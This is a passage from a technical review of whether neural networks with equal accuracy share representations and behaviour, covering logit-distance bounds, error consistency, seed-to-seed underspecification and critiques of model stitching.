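| Model 1 | 0.998 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| Model 2 | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

The KL divergence is 0.0018 × log 19, or about 0.005. If both models became more confident and the small probabilities shrank tenfold, so would the divergence. But the models' probabilities for ships and horses would still differ by a factor of 19, and these ratios determine the representation in Roeder and colleagues' proof. In simulations of the construction, Nielsen and colleagues reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the mean CCA correlation stayed at about 0.001 or lower.

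They found a similar rearrangement in practice. Two ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with a two-dimensional last hidden layer, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean CCA correlation of only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. So equally good models can have dissimilar representations. The pair is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1, almost as large as their test loss. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, so the arrangement may vary more than it would in an ordinary network.

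#### A distance that does limit dissimilarity

Nielsen and colleagues then defined a distance between output distributions that does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. Its main part compares log-probabilities, which give unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. For each label *y*, it measures

SDₓ[ log *p*(*y*|*x*)/*ψ*(*y*) − log *p*′(*y*|*x*)/*ψ*′(*y*) ]

where SDₓ is the standard deviation over inputs. The scaling factor *ψ*(*y*) is the standard deviation of log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*(*y*₀|*x*), for a fixed reference label *y*₀, and *ψ*′(*y*) is the same quantity for the second model. The full distance is the largest of these values and several related ones, including a set that exchanges the roles of inputs and labels. If it is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2*Mε*. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of both *f* and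 *g*, so changing both by matching linear maps that preserve the outputs doesn't affect it.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Both models have the form that Roeder and colleagues studied, with the same labels and the same number of dimensions.
- For some choice of inputs, and of labels that leaves out only one, every matrix of *M* difference vectors that the proof uses is invertible. This is slightly stronger than the diversity condition.
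- The log-probability differences that appear in the scaling factors are not constant, so that no factor is 0.
- The covariance matrices of the quantities being compared, within each model and between the two, are invertible.

Because the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if *ε* is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to be informative. In a simpler classification task with two-dimensional representations, the distance between wider networks was smaller and their representations were more similar, even where the bound was uninformative.

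A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler distance. The logits are the dot products *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) before the model turns them into probabilities. After centring them so that they average 0 for each input, the squared logit distance *d*² is the average squared distance between the two models' logits. The mean CCA correlation between the representations is then at least

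1 − *d*²/(*Mμ*)

where *μ* is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their *M* main directions. In the truck example, the logit distance for that picture is 4.2, and it stays at 4.2 however small the KL divergence becomes.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model gives any label a probability below some value *τ*. The follow-up proves that *d*² is then at most 4(log *τ*)²/*τ* times the divergence. But if *τ* is 0.001, this factor is about 190,000, so even a divergence of 0.0001 allows *d*² to be as large as 19. Language models give most tokens far smaller probabilities, so the guarantee is useless for them in practice.

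The follow-up also tested what this means for distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teachers classified pictures of birds into 33 classes, and a linear readout could also identify an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest:

| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean CCA correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
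| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The students trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on classes, but chance for the attributes was 0.03, so they had lost nearly everything a linear readout could have used to identify attributes. However, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The KL-trained students may therefore have done badly partly because their objective was harder to optimise, and not only because it gives little weight to unlikely labels.

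### Does ordinary training reach the extreme cases?

None of these results shows how often training produces a geometry as extreme as the elephant. Braun and colleagues deliberately ignored how a network reaches its solution, and there is reason to think that gradient descent avoids the more extreme ones. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that under gradient flow in linear and ReLU networks, the difference between the squared norms of successive layers never changes, much like the conserved quantity in Shi and colleagues' autoencoder theorem. If all the weights start near 0, the difference therefore stays near 0.

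That would rule out C as the end point of a run from very small weights, because the squared norms of its two layers are 10 and 1.1, whereas A's layers both have a squared norm of 2. Weight decay penalises the squared weights directly, which favours the minimum-weight-norm family.

The argument is weaker for networks trained in the usual way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) objects that there is no reason to expect balanced layers under practical initialization methods. Some results about low-norm solutions also concern the wrong norm. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) showed that wide linear networks with random starting weights tend towards the solution that minimizes the norm of the overall map. By itself, this only places a network in the least-squares family, which allows almost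 any geometry. For deep nonlinear networks, no theorem establishes that the solution with the smallest weights has a unique geometry.

Experiments with recurrent networks give some support to each side. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) found solutions with unusual geometries by penalising each new network for activity that was linearly predictable from the activity of earlier networks. Standard training had not produced these solutions, which suggests that it favours certain geometries. But Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained thousands of recurrent networks on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks with equal performance could differ greatly internally.

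The reply is therefore not convincing about geometry in general, though it is convincing about elephants, which we would not expect in a normally trained network. Mehrer and colleagues measured variation between seeds that arose in ordinary training, so a low similarity score between two trained networks is still poor evidence that they compute different functions.

### Drift within one animal

The same freedom may explain changes over time in a single brain. The neural activity evoked by a stimulus can change gradually even while the animal's perception and behaviour remain stable. This is called representational drift, and it occurs in several species, brain regions and senses. Braun and colleagues point out that a network moving along its solution manifold would also keep the same outputs while its hidden activity changed, because its readout changes together with its hidden layer. When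 they fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer at the start of a random walk and then kept it fixed, the decoder's errors grew rapidly, although the network's own outputs stayed correct.

A fixed decoder can fail even when the geometry hasn't changed. If drift only rotates the patterns, the decoder fails but the distances between patterns stay the same, as happens within the minimum-norm families. If drift also stretches the patterns, the RDM changes too. Recording the same neurons on different days and comparing both decoder accuracy and RDMs could therefore distinguish pure rotation from stretching. Showing that the brain is moving along a solution manifold would also require evidence that later stages adjust to compensate.

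## Do networks with the same accuracy behave the same?

Two networks can compute the same function with different geometries, so the simplest test of functional equivalence ignores geometry and compares only what the networks do. But "the same behaviour" can mean several things:

| What must match | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of correct answers on a standard test |
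| Individual answers | Which items each network gets right or wrong |
| Confidence | The probabilities each network gives to the possible answers |
| Answers to unfamiliar inputs | Performance on items unlike those in training |
| Response to further training | How each network changes when training continues |

On a single test set, two networks that assign the same probabilities give the same answers, and two that give the same answers have the same accuracy, but neither implication holds in reverse. The last two rows are about whether the networks also match on inputs outside the test set and after their weights change.

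### Measuring shared errors

Two networks that each classify 80 of 100 images correctly might fail on the same 20 images, or on 40 different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with error consistency, the agreement beyond what the two accuracies alone would produce. Two networks agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, they should agree on a fraction

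*c*ₑₓₚ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

of the items. If they actually agree on a fraction *c*ₒᵦₛ, their error consistency is

κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ) / (1 − *c*ₑₓₚ)

Suppose that, out of 100 images, both networks are right on 72 and wrong on 12, and each is right on 8 that the other gets wrong. Both have an accuracy of 80%, and they agree on 84 images. Independent errors would give an agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when accuracies are equal, a κ of 0.5 is what we would expect if the second network copied the first on half the items and answered the rest independently.

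When accuracies differ, κ is harder to interpret. Networks with accuracies of 95% and 60% must disagree on at least 35% of the items, so their κ can't exceed 0.15, even if the better network fails only where the weaker one also fails. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. When they reanalysed published comparisons, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.

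People's errors vary too. *More Accurate, Less Human*, a 2026 study of visual grouping, found that κ between pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Some of this range comes from differences in accuracy, which varied from 0.59 to 0.84. Two people at those extremes could not have had a κ above 0.43.

### Same score, different generalisation

Networks with the same accuracy can behave very differently. In a well-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, training each copy further to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

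On the standard test, all 100 instances scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of instances gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. Two networks that give an item the same label are either both right or both wrong about it, so the average error consistency must have been at least about 0.74. The instances were therefore very similar by the first two criteria.

McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. For example, if a doctor visited a lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor, although both sentences contain the same words. On pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. An instance that scores 0% always treats the swapped sentence as implied, as a network relying on shared words would. The standard test contained too few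 such cases to distinguish these instances from the others. But results were reasonably consistent across instances in five of the six main HANS categories.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would make the instances vary even more. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supports this:

| Test items | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
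|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS items where the shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The defects that result from underspecification vary from seed to seed. A more familiar problem is a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training distribution. Training favors such a shortcut whatever the seed, so we would expect all well-trained networks to share the resulting defect.

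D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seed. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, which rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. Pairs of networks gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet photographs and to 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

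The 51% figure partly reflects low accuracy. The networks labelled only 26% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, and two networks that are both wrong can easily choose different wrong labels. But their accuracies on ObjectNet also varied more than they would have if errors had fallen at random among the networks (*p* = 0.002), so some seeds were systematically better than others at labelling the unfamiliar pictures. This was not the case on ImageNet (*p* = 0.203).

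Confidence can differ in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared two of the networks on calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. The networks' calibration was nearly the same on the four camera types used in training, but clearly different on a fifth.

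Recurrent networks show similar variation. Huang and Rajan found that networks that performed equally well on their training task could behave differently on sequences twice as long as those used in training.

### Language models since 2025

Van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia models trained from different seeds. The models had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers by the end of training. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. This κ compares the answers themselves, not just whether they are right. Most of the improvement in accuracy came after step 1,000, so the models answered more questions correctly even as they agreed less.

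Average scores on grammar tests look more stable. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations. On the study's learning scale, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020 and exceeded 0.160 in a tenth of cases. When accuracy is well above chance, these gaps correspond to about 1 and 8 percentage points of accuracy. Seeds with similar average scores could still have failed on different sentences.

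Fehlauer and colleagues point out that correlating two models' predictions can miss a difference in confidence. If two models rank words by frequency in the same way but one is more confident, their predictions correlate almost perfectly even though the probabilities differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence detects this difference. By that measure, the Pythia seeds were further apart on rare words at the end of training than at the start, but they agreed closely on words that were highly predictable from context.

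Repeating only the fine-tuning with a different seed can also change behaviour that matters in practice. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, though randomness in generating the answers contributed to this range. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), scores for cognitive biases varied moderately across three seeds, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied slightly less.

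The fully retrained models in the Pythia comparison have at most 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. We can't infer from this comparison how much the strongest language models would vary if their developers retrained them from scratch.

### Do networks differ in the way people do?

Mehrer and colleagues had shown that the seed changes a network's geometry, but not whether it also changes behaviour. Fung, Murty and Rahnev tested this with three sets of human data in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture* (2025). In the three tasks, 36 people sorted objects into 16 categories, 60 identified digits, and 20 judged the tilt of a striped patch. For each task, the researchers trained several architectures to similar accuracy, with as many instances of each architecture as there were people.

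Some instances were reliably more accurate than others or consistently biased towards certain answers. Fung and colleagues also correlated the instances' responses image by image. Average correlations ranged from 0.203 to 0.836 across behavioural measures, including accuracy, confidence and reaction time. The seed therefore changed which images were hard for an instance, as well as its overall score.

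*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* compared the 60 people in the digit task with 60 instances of each of three architectures. The instances varied substantially, in ways that resembled the differences among people. An instance that resembled a particular person in accuracy also tended to resemble that person in confidence and response time, and using such matches improved predictions of the person's responses.

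This is better evidence of a resemblance than a similar amount of variation would be, because two populations can vary by the same amount in unrelated ways. It doesn't show that the variation has the same cause, because people also differ in experience, attention and eyesight, whereas these instances differed only in their random starting weights.

The result also holds outside image recognition. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* describes 200 networks that learned to classify a signal's frequency as high or low. Their choices and reaction times varied greatly, even though the networks differed only in their starting weights.

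### Does geometry predict behaviour?

In the ReSi benchmark, differences in geometry predicted differences in outputs only moderately, with a rank correlation of at most 0.63 in the three examples above. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) asked whether networks' geometries become the same once their accuracies do.

Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, with identical starting weights within each pair. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. These matched networks still disagreed on 3.06% of the images. CKA, averaged over two layers, was 0.86. In a separate set of five pairs, the difference in geometry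 had not shrunk after 50,000 shared training steps.

A disagreement of 3% is large for networks this accurate. After 10,000 shared steps, the average accuracies for the two orders were 98.60% and 98.48%, and the networks disagreed on 2.74% of images. At least one network must be wrong wherever they disagree, so they could have disagreed on at most 2.91% of images. If all these figures refer to the same images, the networks shared very few errors, and their error consistency was about 0.1 or less.

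Mutlu also trained new linear readouts on the networks' last hidden layers. The average advantage of one training order over the other was 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled images per digit and 0.58 points with 50. Readouts could therefore extract nearly the same information from either geometry when they had enough examples, but one geometry made learning from few examples slightly easier. Because these are averages of signed differences, larger differences within individual pairs may have cancelled out. The experiment is also small, and it varies training history while keeping the seed fixed within each pair, so it doesn't show how much two seeds would differ.

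How closely geometry and behaviour are linked may depend on the size of the starting weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) found that in linear networks, similarity in behaviour mirrored similarity in neural activity when the starting weights were small, but not when they were large. This fits the proofs that small starting weights keep the layers balanced, which limits how much the hidden geometry can vary without changing the outputs.

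### Equal response to further training

Two networks that behave alike now may still change differently when training continues. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, therefore treats two checkpoints (saved states of a network during training) as equivalent if they respond alike when a researcher disturbs training and then lets it continue. Equivalence is always relative to a particular disturbance and length of further training.

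Truong trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, where the count returns to 0 after 96. Truong continued training from each of 114 checkpoints three times as normal and three times with weight decay tripled for the first 200 steps, and paired each disturbed run with a normal run that used the same sequence of data. The response was the difference in the logarithm of the test error between the paired runs after 500 steps.

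For the criterion to be useful, a checkpoint must respond in much the same way each time. Truong measured this by comparing the variance between checkpoints with the variance between repeated continuations of one checkpoint:

0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0095) = 0.93

The response was therefore highly repeatable. The figure fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, as chance differences between continuations accumulated.

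Truong then tried to predict the response from 15 descriptors of each checkpoint. Five, such as the effective number of dimensions, described its representations and outputs, and the other ten described its weights and gradients. Within a training run, the descriptors helped predict which checkpoints would respond unusually strongly or weakly, even after accounting for the size of the weights and the current error.

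Matching checkpoints across runs was less successful. For each checkpoint, Truong used the descriptors to choose the most similar one from a run with a different seed and weight decay. The responses of these pairs were 16.1% closer than those of pairs chosen by weight size and error alone. But when Truong shuffled the descriptors' additional information between runs, the improvement was at least as large in 30% of shuffles, so the gain is not evidence that the descriptors can identify equivalent checkpoints.

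The test could have missed a weak effect. When Truong planted an artificial signal in the descriptors, the test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal the real descriptors seemed to contain. The experiment also covers only one task and one architecture, and all the checkpoints come from before the networks first reached 95% test accuracy. The descriptors are a few summary numbers, much coarser than a full RDM, so a more detailed comparison of geometry might still predict how finished networks respond to further training.

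## Does swapping representations between networks show that they do the same job?

Model stitching tests whether parts of two networks are interchangeable, which comparing their outputs can't establish. It connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. If the combination is as accurate as the receiver was on its own, the receiver's late layers can work with the sender's representation. Later experiments contradict the stronger conclusion, drawn by several researchers, that the two representations hold much the same information.

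### How stitching works

1. Train both networks in the usual way and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer at which to cut. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Insert a small new layer between the two halves and train only that layer.
4. Measure the accuracy of the combined network on test data and compare it with the receiver's own accuracy.

If *f*(*x*) is the sender's activity at the cut and *g* stands for the receiver's late layers, the stitched network computes

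*h*(*x*) = *g*(*W f*(*x*) + *b*)

and training adjusts only *W* and *b*. The stitching layer is affine, meaning that it applies a linear map and then a shift. In a convolutional network it applies the same *W* and *b* at every position in the image, and in a transformer it applies them to every token.

Networks A and C, which compute the same function with different hidden geometries, show why the extra layer is necessary. C's readout divides the first hidden number by three, so if we connect A's hidden layer to it directly, the input (1, 0) produces (0.33, 0) instead of (1, 0). A stitching layer that triples the first number corrects this for every input, so A and C are perfectly interchangeable by this test.

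Studies differ in what they train the stitching layer to reproduce. In this table, *r*(*x*) is the receiver's own activity at the cut, and cross-entropy is an error that grows as a network gives less probability to the target:

| Method | Target | Quantity minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Label matching | The true labels | Cross-entropy between *h*(*x*) and the correct label |
| Output matching | The receiver's outputs | Cross-entropy between *h*(*x*) and the receiver's probabilities for *x* |
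| Direct matching | The receiver's activity | ‖*W f*(*x*) + *b* − *r*(*x*)‖ |

Direct matching fits a linear regression from one representation to the other, then tests whether the receiving network still works. Label and output matching are more lenient because the stitching layer only has to reproduce the aspects of the activity that affect the final output.

### The early successes

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet with those of another network trained on ImageNet. AlexNet alone misclassified 43% of ImageNet photographs. Without a stitching layer, the combined network misclassified more than 99%. With one, the error was 43% when the networks were joined after the first convolutional layer, 46% after the second, third or fourth, and 50% after the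 fifth. When the early layers came from a network trained to recognise places instead, the error after the fifth layer was 65%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to a task. The networks differed somewhat in architecture, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the seed.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) asked whether good networks are all alike inside or each different. They trained two copies of each of six image networks from different starting weights and stitched each pair at a series of layers, using label matching. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points, even though CKA between such copies could be close to 0. Replacing the early layers of an ordinary classifier with those of a network that had learned features without labels raised the error by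 at most 5 points.

Bansal and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training almost always produces networks that can be stitched in this way, and inferred that two seeds have "essentially equivalent internal representations". They preferred stitching to CKA partly because irrelevant activity doesn't affect it. If we add 1,000 random noise units to a representation, its CKA with the original falls, but a stitching layer can give those units zero weight.

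Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together pairs of networks trained from different random seeds, using three convolutional architectures. With output matching, ResNet-20 kept nearly all of its accuracy at most of its layers. Its lowest result was 80% of the receiver's accuracy, when stitched after the first convolutional layer. Direct matching did much worse and failed at several layers. Wider networks could be stitched more successfully than narrow ones.

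They also showed that stitching depends only loosely on geometry. They stitched a network to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to keep accuracy high while making CKA as low as possible. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas successful stitches between different seeds of the same type of network had an average CKA of 0.92.

Because of this flexibility, a stitching layer might create a match instead of finding one. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by using an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer could not learn the task by itself. However, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of a small image network could feed into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. An early layer normally receives activity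 close to the raw image, whereas a late layer has already discarded much of the image. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing activity that differed from what the receiver normally gets but led to the same answers.

### Colour patches in a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference on networks known to rely on different information. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1, so either colour or shape was enough to identify the digit. They trained one network on images in which only colour predicted the label and another on images in which only shape did. Label matching on images with both cues connected the colour network to the shape network at every layer tested, and the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

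The colour network might still have passed on shape information that it never used. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain colour patches and a receiver on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitching layer on colour patches alone. The patches contained no digits, so the sender had no shape information to pass on. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on real digits.

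They then replaced the sender with random numbers. For each of the ten classes, they drew one random vector and made 6,000 variants by adding a little noise. These vectors, which represent nothing at all, also worked as input to a digit classifier. Similar experiments with larger networks gave the following accuracies at three of the six places where Smith and colleagues cut them:

| Sender and receiver | First cut | Third cut | Last cut | Receiver on its own task |
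|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into an ImageNet network | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network (ten classes) into a birdsong network | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Network trained on repainted photographs into an ImageNet network | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

In the second row, the stitching layer learned to assign each class of photograph to an arbitrary species of bird. The repainted photographs in the third row have misleading textures, so a network has to rely on shape to classify them.

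### Why the swaps succeed

A small example shows how little the stitching layer has to do. Suppose that the sender's activity for red patches clusters around (0, 0), for green patches around (1, 0) and for blue patches around (0, 1). Suppose also that the receiver gives the labels 0, 1 and 2 to activity near (5, 5), (2, 9) and (8, 3). The stitching layer

(*u*, *v*) → (5 − 3*u* + 3*v*, 5 + 4*u* − 2*v*)

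sends each colour's centre exactly to the place for its digit. If the clusters are tight enough, every patch lands close enough to get the right label.

We could have chosen any other three places, because an affine map can send any three points that don't lie on one line to any three targets. The same holds for *k* class centres whenever the *k* − 1 differences between one centre and the others are linearly independent. Ten classes therefore need only nine dimensions, and most layers have many more. The stitching layer in a convolutional network has less freedom because it must treat every position alike, but it evidently still has enough in many cases.

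The explanation implies that stitching should also work when the labels are rearranged. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitched network performed well, especially at later layers, even though the original network has different activity for a 7 and an 8. Accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters more diffuse, which also fits the explanation.

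*Model Alignment Search* (2025) reports that stitching between recurrent networks was almost perfect even when the connecting layer could pass on only two dimensions of activity.

These results show that a successful stitch doesn't establish that two networks hold the same information. Two seeds of one network may still do so, and Bansal and colleagues' measurements still stand. But those measurements are much weaker evidence about later layers, where any accurate classifier has largely separated its classes. For instance, McCoy and colleagues' BERT models had nearly the same accuracy on a standard test but relied on a shortcut to different degrees. Stitching their last layers and testing the result on the same standard test would probably not have revealed this difference.

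The control with an untrained sender doesn't rule out the cluster explanation. An untrained network fails at late layers because it has not separated the classes, but a network that had separated them using the wrong cue would pass. That explanation applies less to natural photographs at early layers, where the classes still overlap, so success between two seeds there is better evidence that they extract similar features. However, the untrained sender's penalty was also smaller at those layers.

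Smith and colleagues also argue that a gain in accuracy doesn't show which representation is better. Bansal and colleagues had found that early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and took this as evidence that more data produces better versions of the same features. But in the digit experiments, the colour network improved the shape network and, at some layers, the shape network improved the colour network, which can't mean that each is better than the other. Even stitching a network to itself raised its accuracy, so the stitching layer must do some useful processing of its own.

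*Represented but misread* (2026) adds a caution about using stitching to locate a difference between networks. The study built hybrids from a language model and a further-trained version of it, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. Some hybrids' performance did not fall between that of the two originals. The study concludes that the early layers' weights can be enough to carry the difference between the versions into another network, but that this does not prove the early layers compute it.

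### When a stitch fails

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a better stitching layer. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that the measured accuracy is therefore only a lower bound. In their experiments, training from the direct-matching solution gave consistently good results, while training from random starting points sometimes gave poor ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that clustered noise failed at the first cuts of the ImageNet network only because they trained the stitching layer too briefly.

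*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that standard stitching methods often failed on large pretrained vision models, particularly at early layers. The study still obtained stitched models that consistently outperformed controls in which a model was stitched to itself, so the standard methods' failures were not evidence that the models were incompatible.

If the same training procedure can stitch the receiver to itself at the same layer but can't connect the sender, poor optimisation is less likely to explain the failure. A failure of label matching is then stronger evidence against functional equivalence than a failure of direct matching, because label matching can succeed with any activity that leads to the right answer.

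### Matching activity instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, traced the problem to how researchers train the stitching layer. They trained ten seeds each of ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and stitched every layer to every other, both within a network and between seeds. They then checked how often a layer's best match was itself or, in another seed, the layer at the same depth:

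| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

With label matching, some layers appeared more similar to a different layer than to themselves. No sensible measure of similarity should allow this.

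To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell its ordinary activity from its activity for unrelated images. The detectors could often perfectly separate the receiver's ordinary activity from the activity supplied by a label-matched stitching layer. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training had started from a stitching layer that changed nothing. The receiver was therefore giving correct labels to activity unlike any that its own early layers produce, as Hernandez and colleagues had suspected. Direct matching gave high accuracy only when the activity it supplied looked ordinary.

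Success with direct matching is thus stronger evidence than success with label matching, because the sender's activity must predict what the receiver's own early layers would have produced. Failure is weaker evidence, because direct matching penalizes large errors even when they don't affect the output. It also gives little weight to small errors, which can still push an image across the boundary between two classes. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, direct matching between networks trained from different seeds failed at several layers where output matching showed that the receiver could use the sender's representation.

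Direct matching also doesn't solve the problem Smith and colleagues raised. If colour and shape always go together in the images, one network's response to colour can predict another's response to shape. To separate the two cues, researchers need images that pair the same colours with different shapes.

### Inputs that the sender represents identically

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, construct such images from the sender itself. For each training photograph *x*, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activity at the cut is almost the same as for *x*. The resulting image *x*′ satisfies

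‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖ ≤ *ρ*

for some small tolerance *ρ*. They train the stitching layer on these synthetic images, with the receiver's response to *x*′ as the target, and test it on ordinary photographs.

Suppose the sender responds only to colour and the receiver only to shape. For a red 0, *x*′ could be almost any red image, and the receiver's response to it has nothing to do with zeros. So the stitching layer learns from targets that are useless for real digits, and the stitched network fails the test. If both networks ignore the same aspects of an image, the receiver responds to *x*′ much as it does to *x*, and the stitching layer learns the usual mapping.

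The method needs output matching or direct matching. With label matching, *x*′ has the same target as *x* and produces nearly the same activity in the sender, so using *x*′ in place of *x* changes nothing. Athanasiadis and colleagues used this to check the synthetic images. Label matching gave similar results with synthetic and ordinary images, so the synthetic images had kept the information that the sender extracts.

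In one experiment, four networks passed their representations to the same receiver, a CIFAR-10 classifier. The senders were the receiver itself, a network trained from another seed, a network that had first learned features without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel gave away the class. With ordinary stitching, all four looked very similar to the receiver at deep layers, whichever training target was used. With synthetic images, the network that relied on the pixel quickly fell to chance. The other three fell less sharply, with the receiver itself scoring highest, then the other seed, then the network that had first learned without labels.

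The new method also reduced a second fault, which is that stitching layers can exploit cues absent from both networks' training. Athanasiadis and colleagues marked the images used for stitching with pixels that gave away the correct answer. Ordinary stitching layers learned to use these pixels, but layers trained on the synthetic images mostly did not.

Earlier work also found a gap between seeds. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks were insensitive to the same image changes only in their early layers, and CKA overestimated how much they shared. When both networks were trained adversarially, on images altered to cause mistakes, the overlap extended to all layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues likewise found that pairs of adversarially trained networks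 were more similar than other pairs.

Passing this test is the best evidence from stitching that two networks rely on the same features, because it shows that the receiver can use the sender's representation and that both networks disregard the same differences between images. A failure shows that the networks treat some possible images differently, but these may be artificial patterns that neither would ever receive in use, so two networks trained from different seeds could fail and still treat every real photograph alike. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard exists for judging which version of the test is most faithful, and they tested only image classifiers.

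### Equivalence for a stated task

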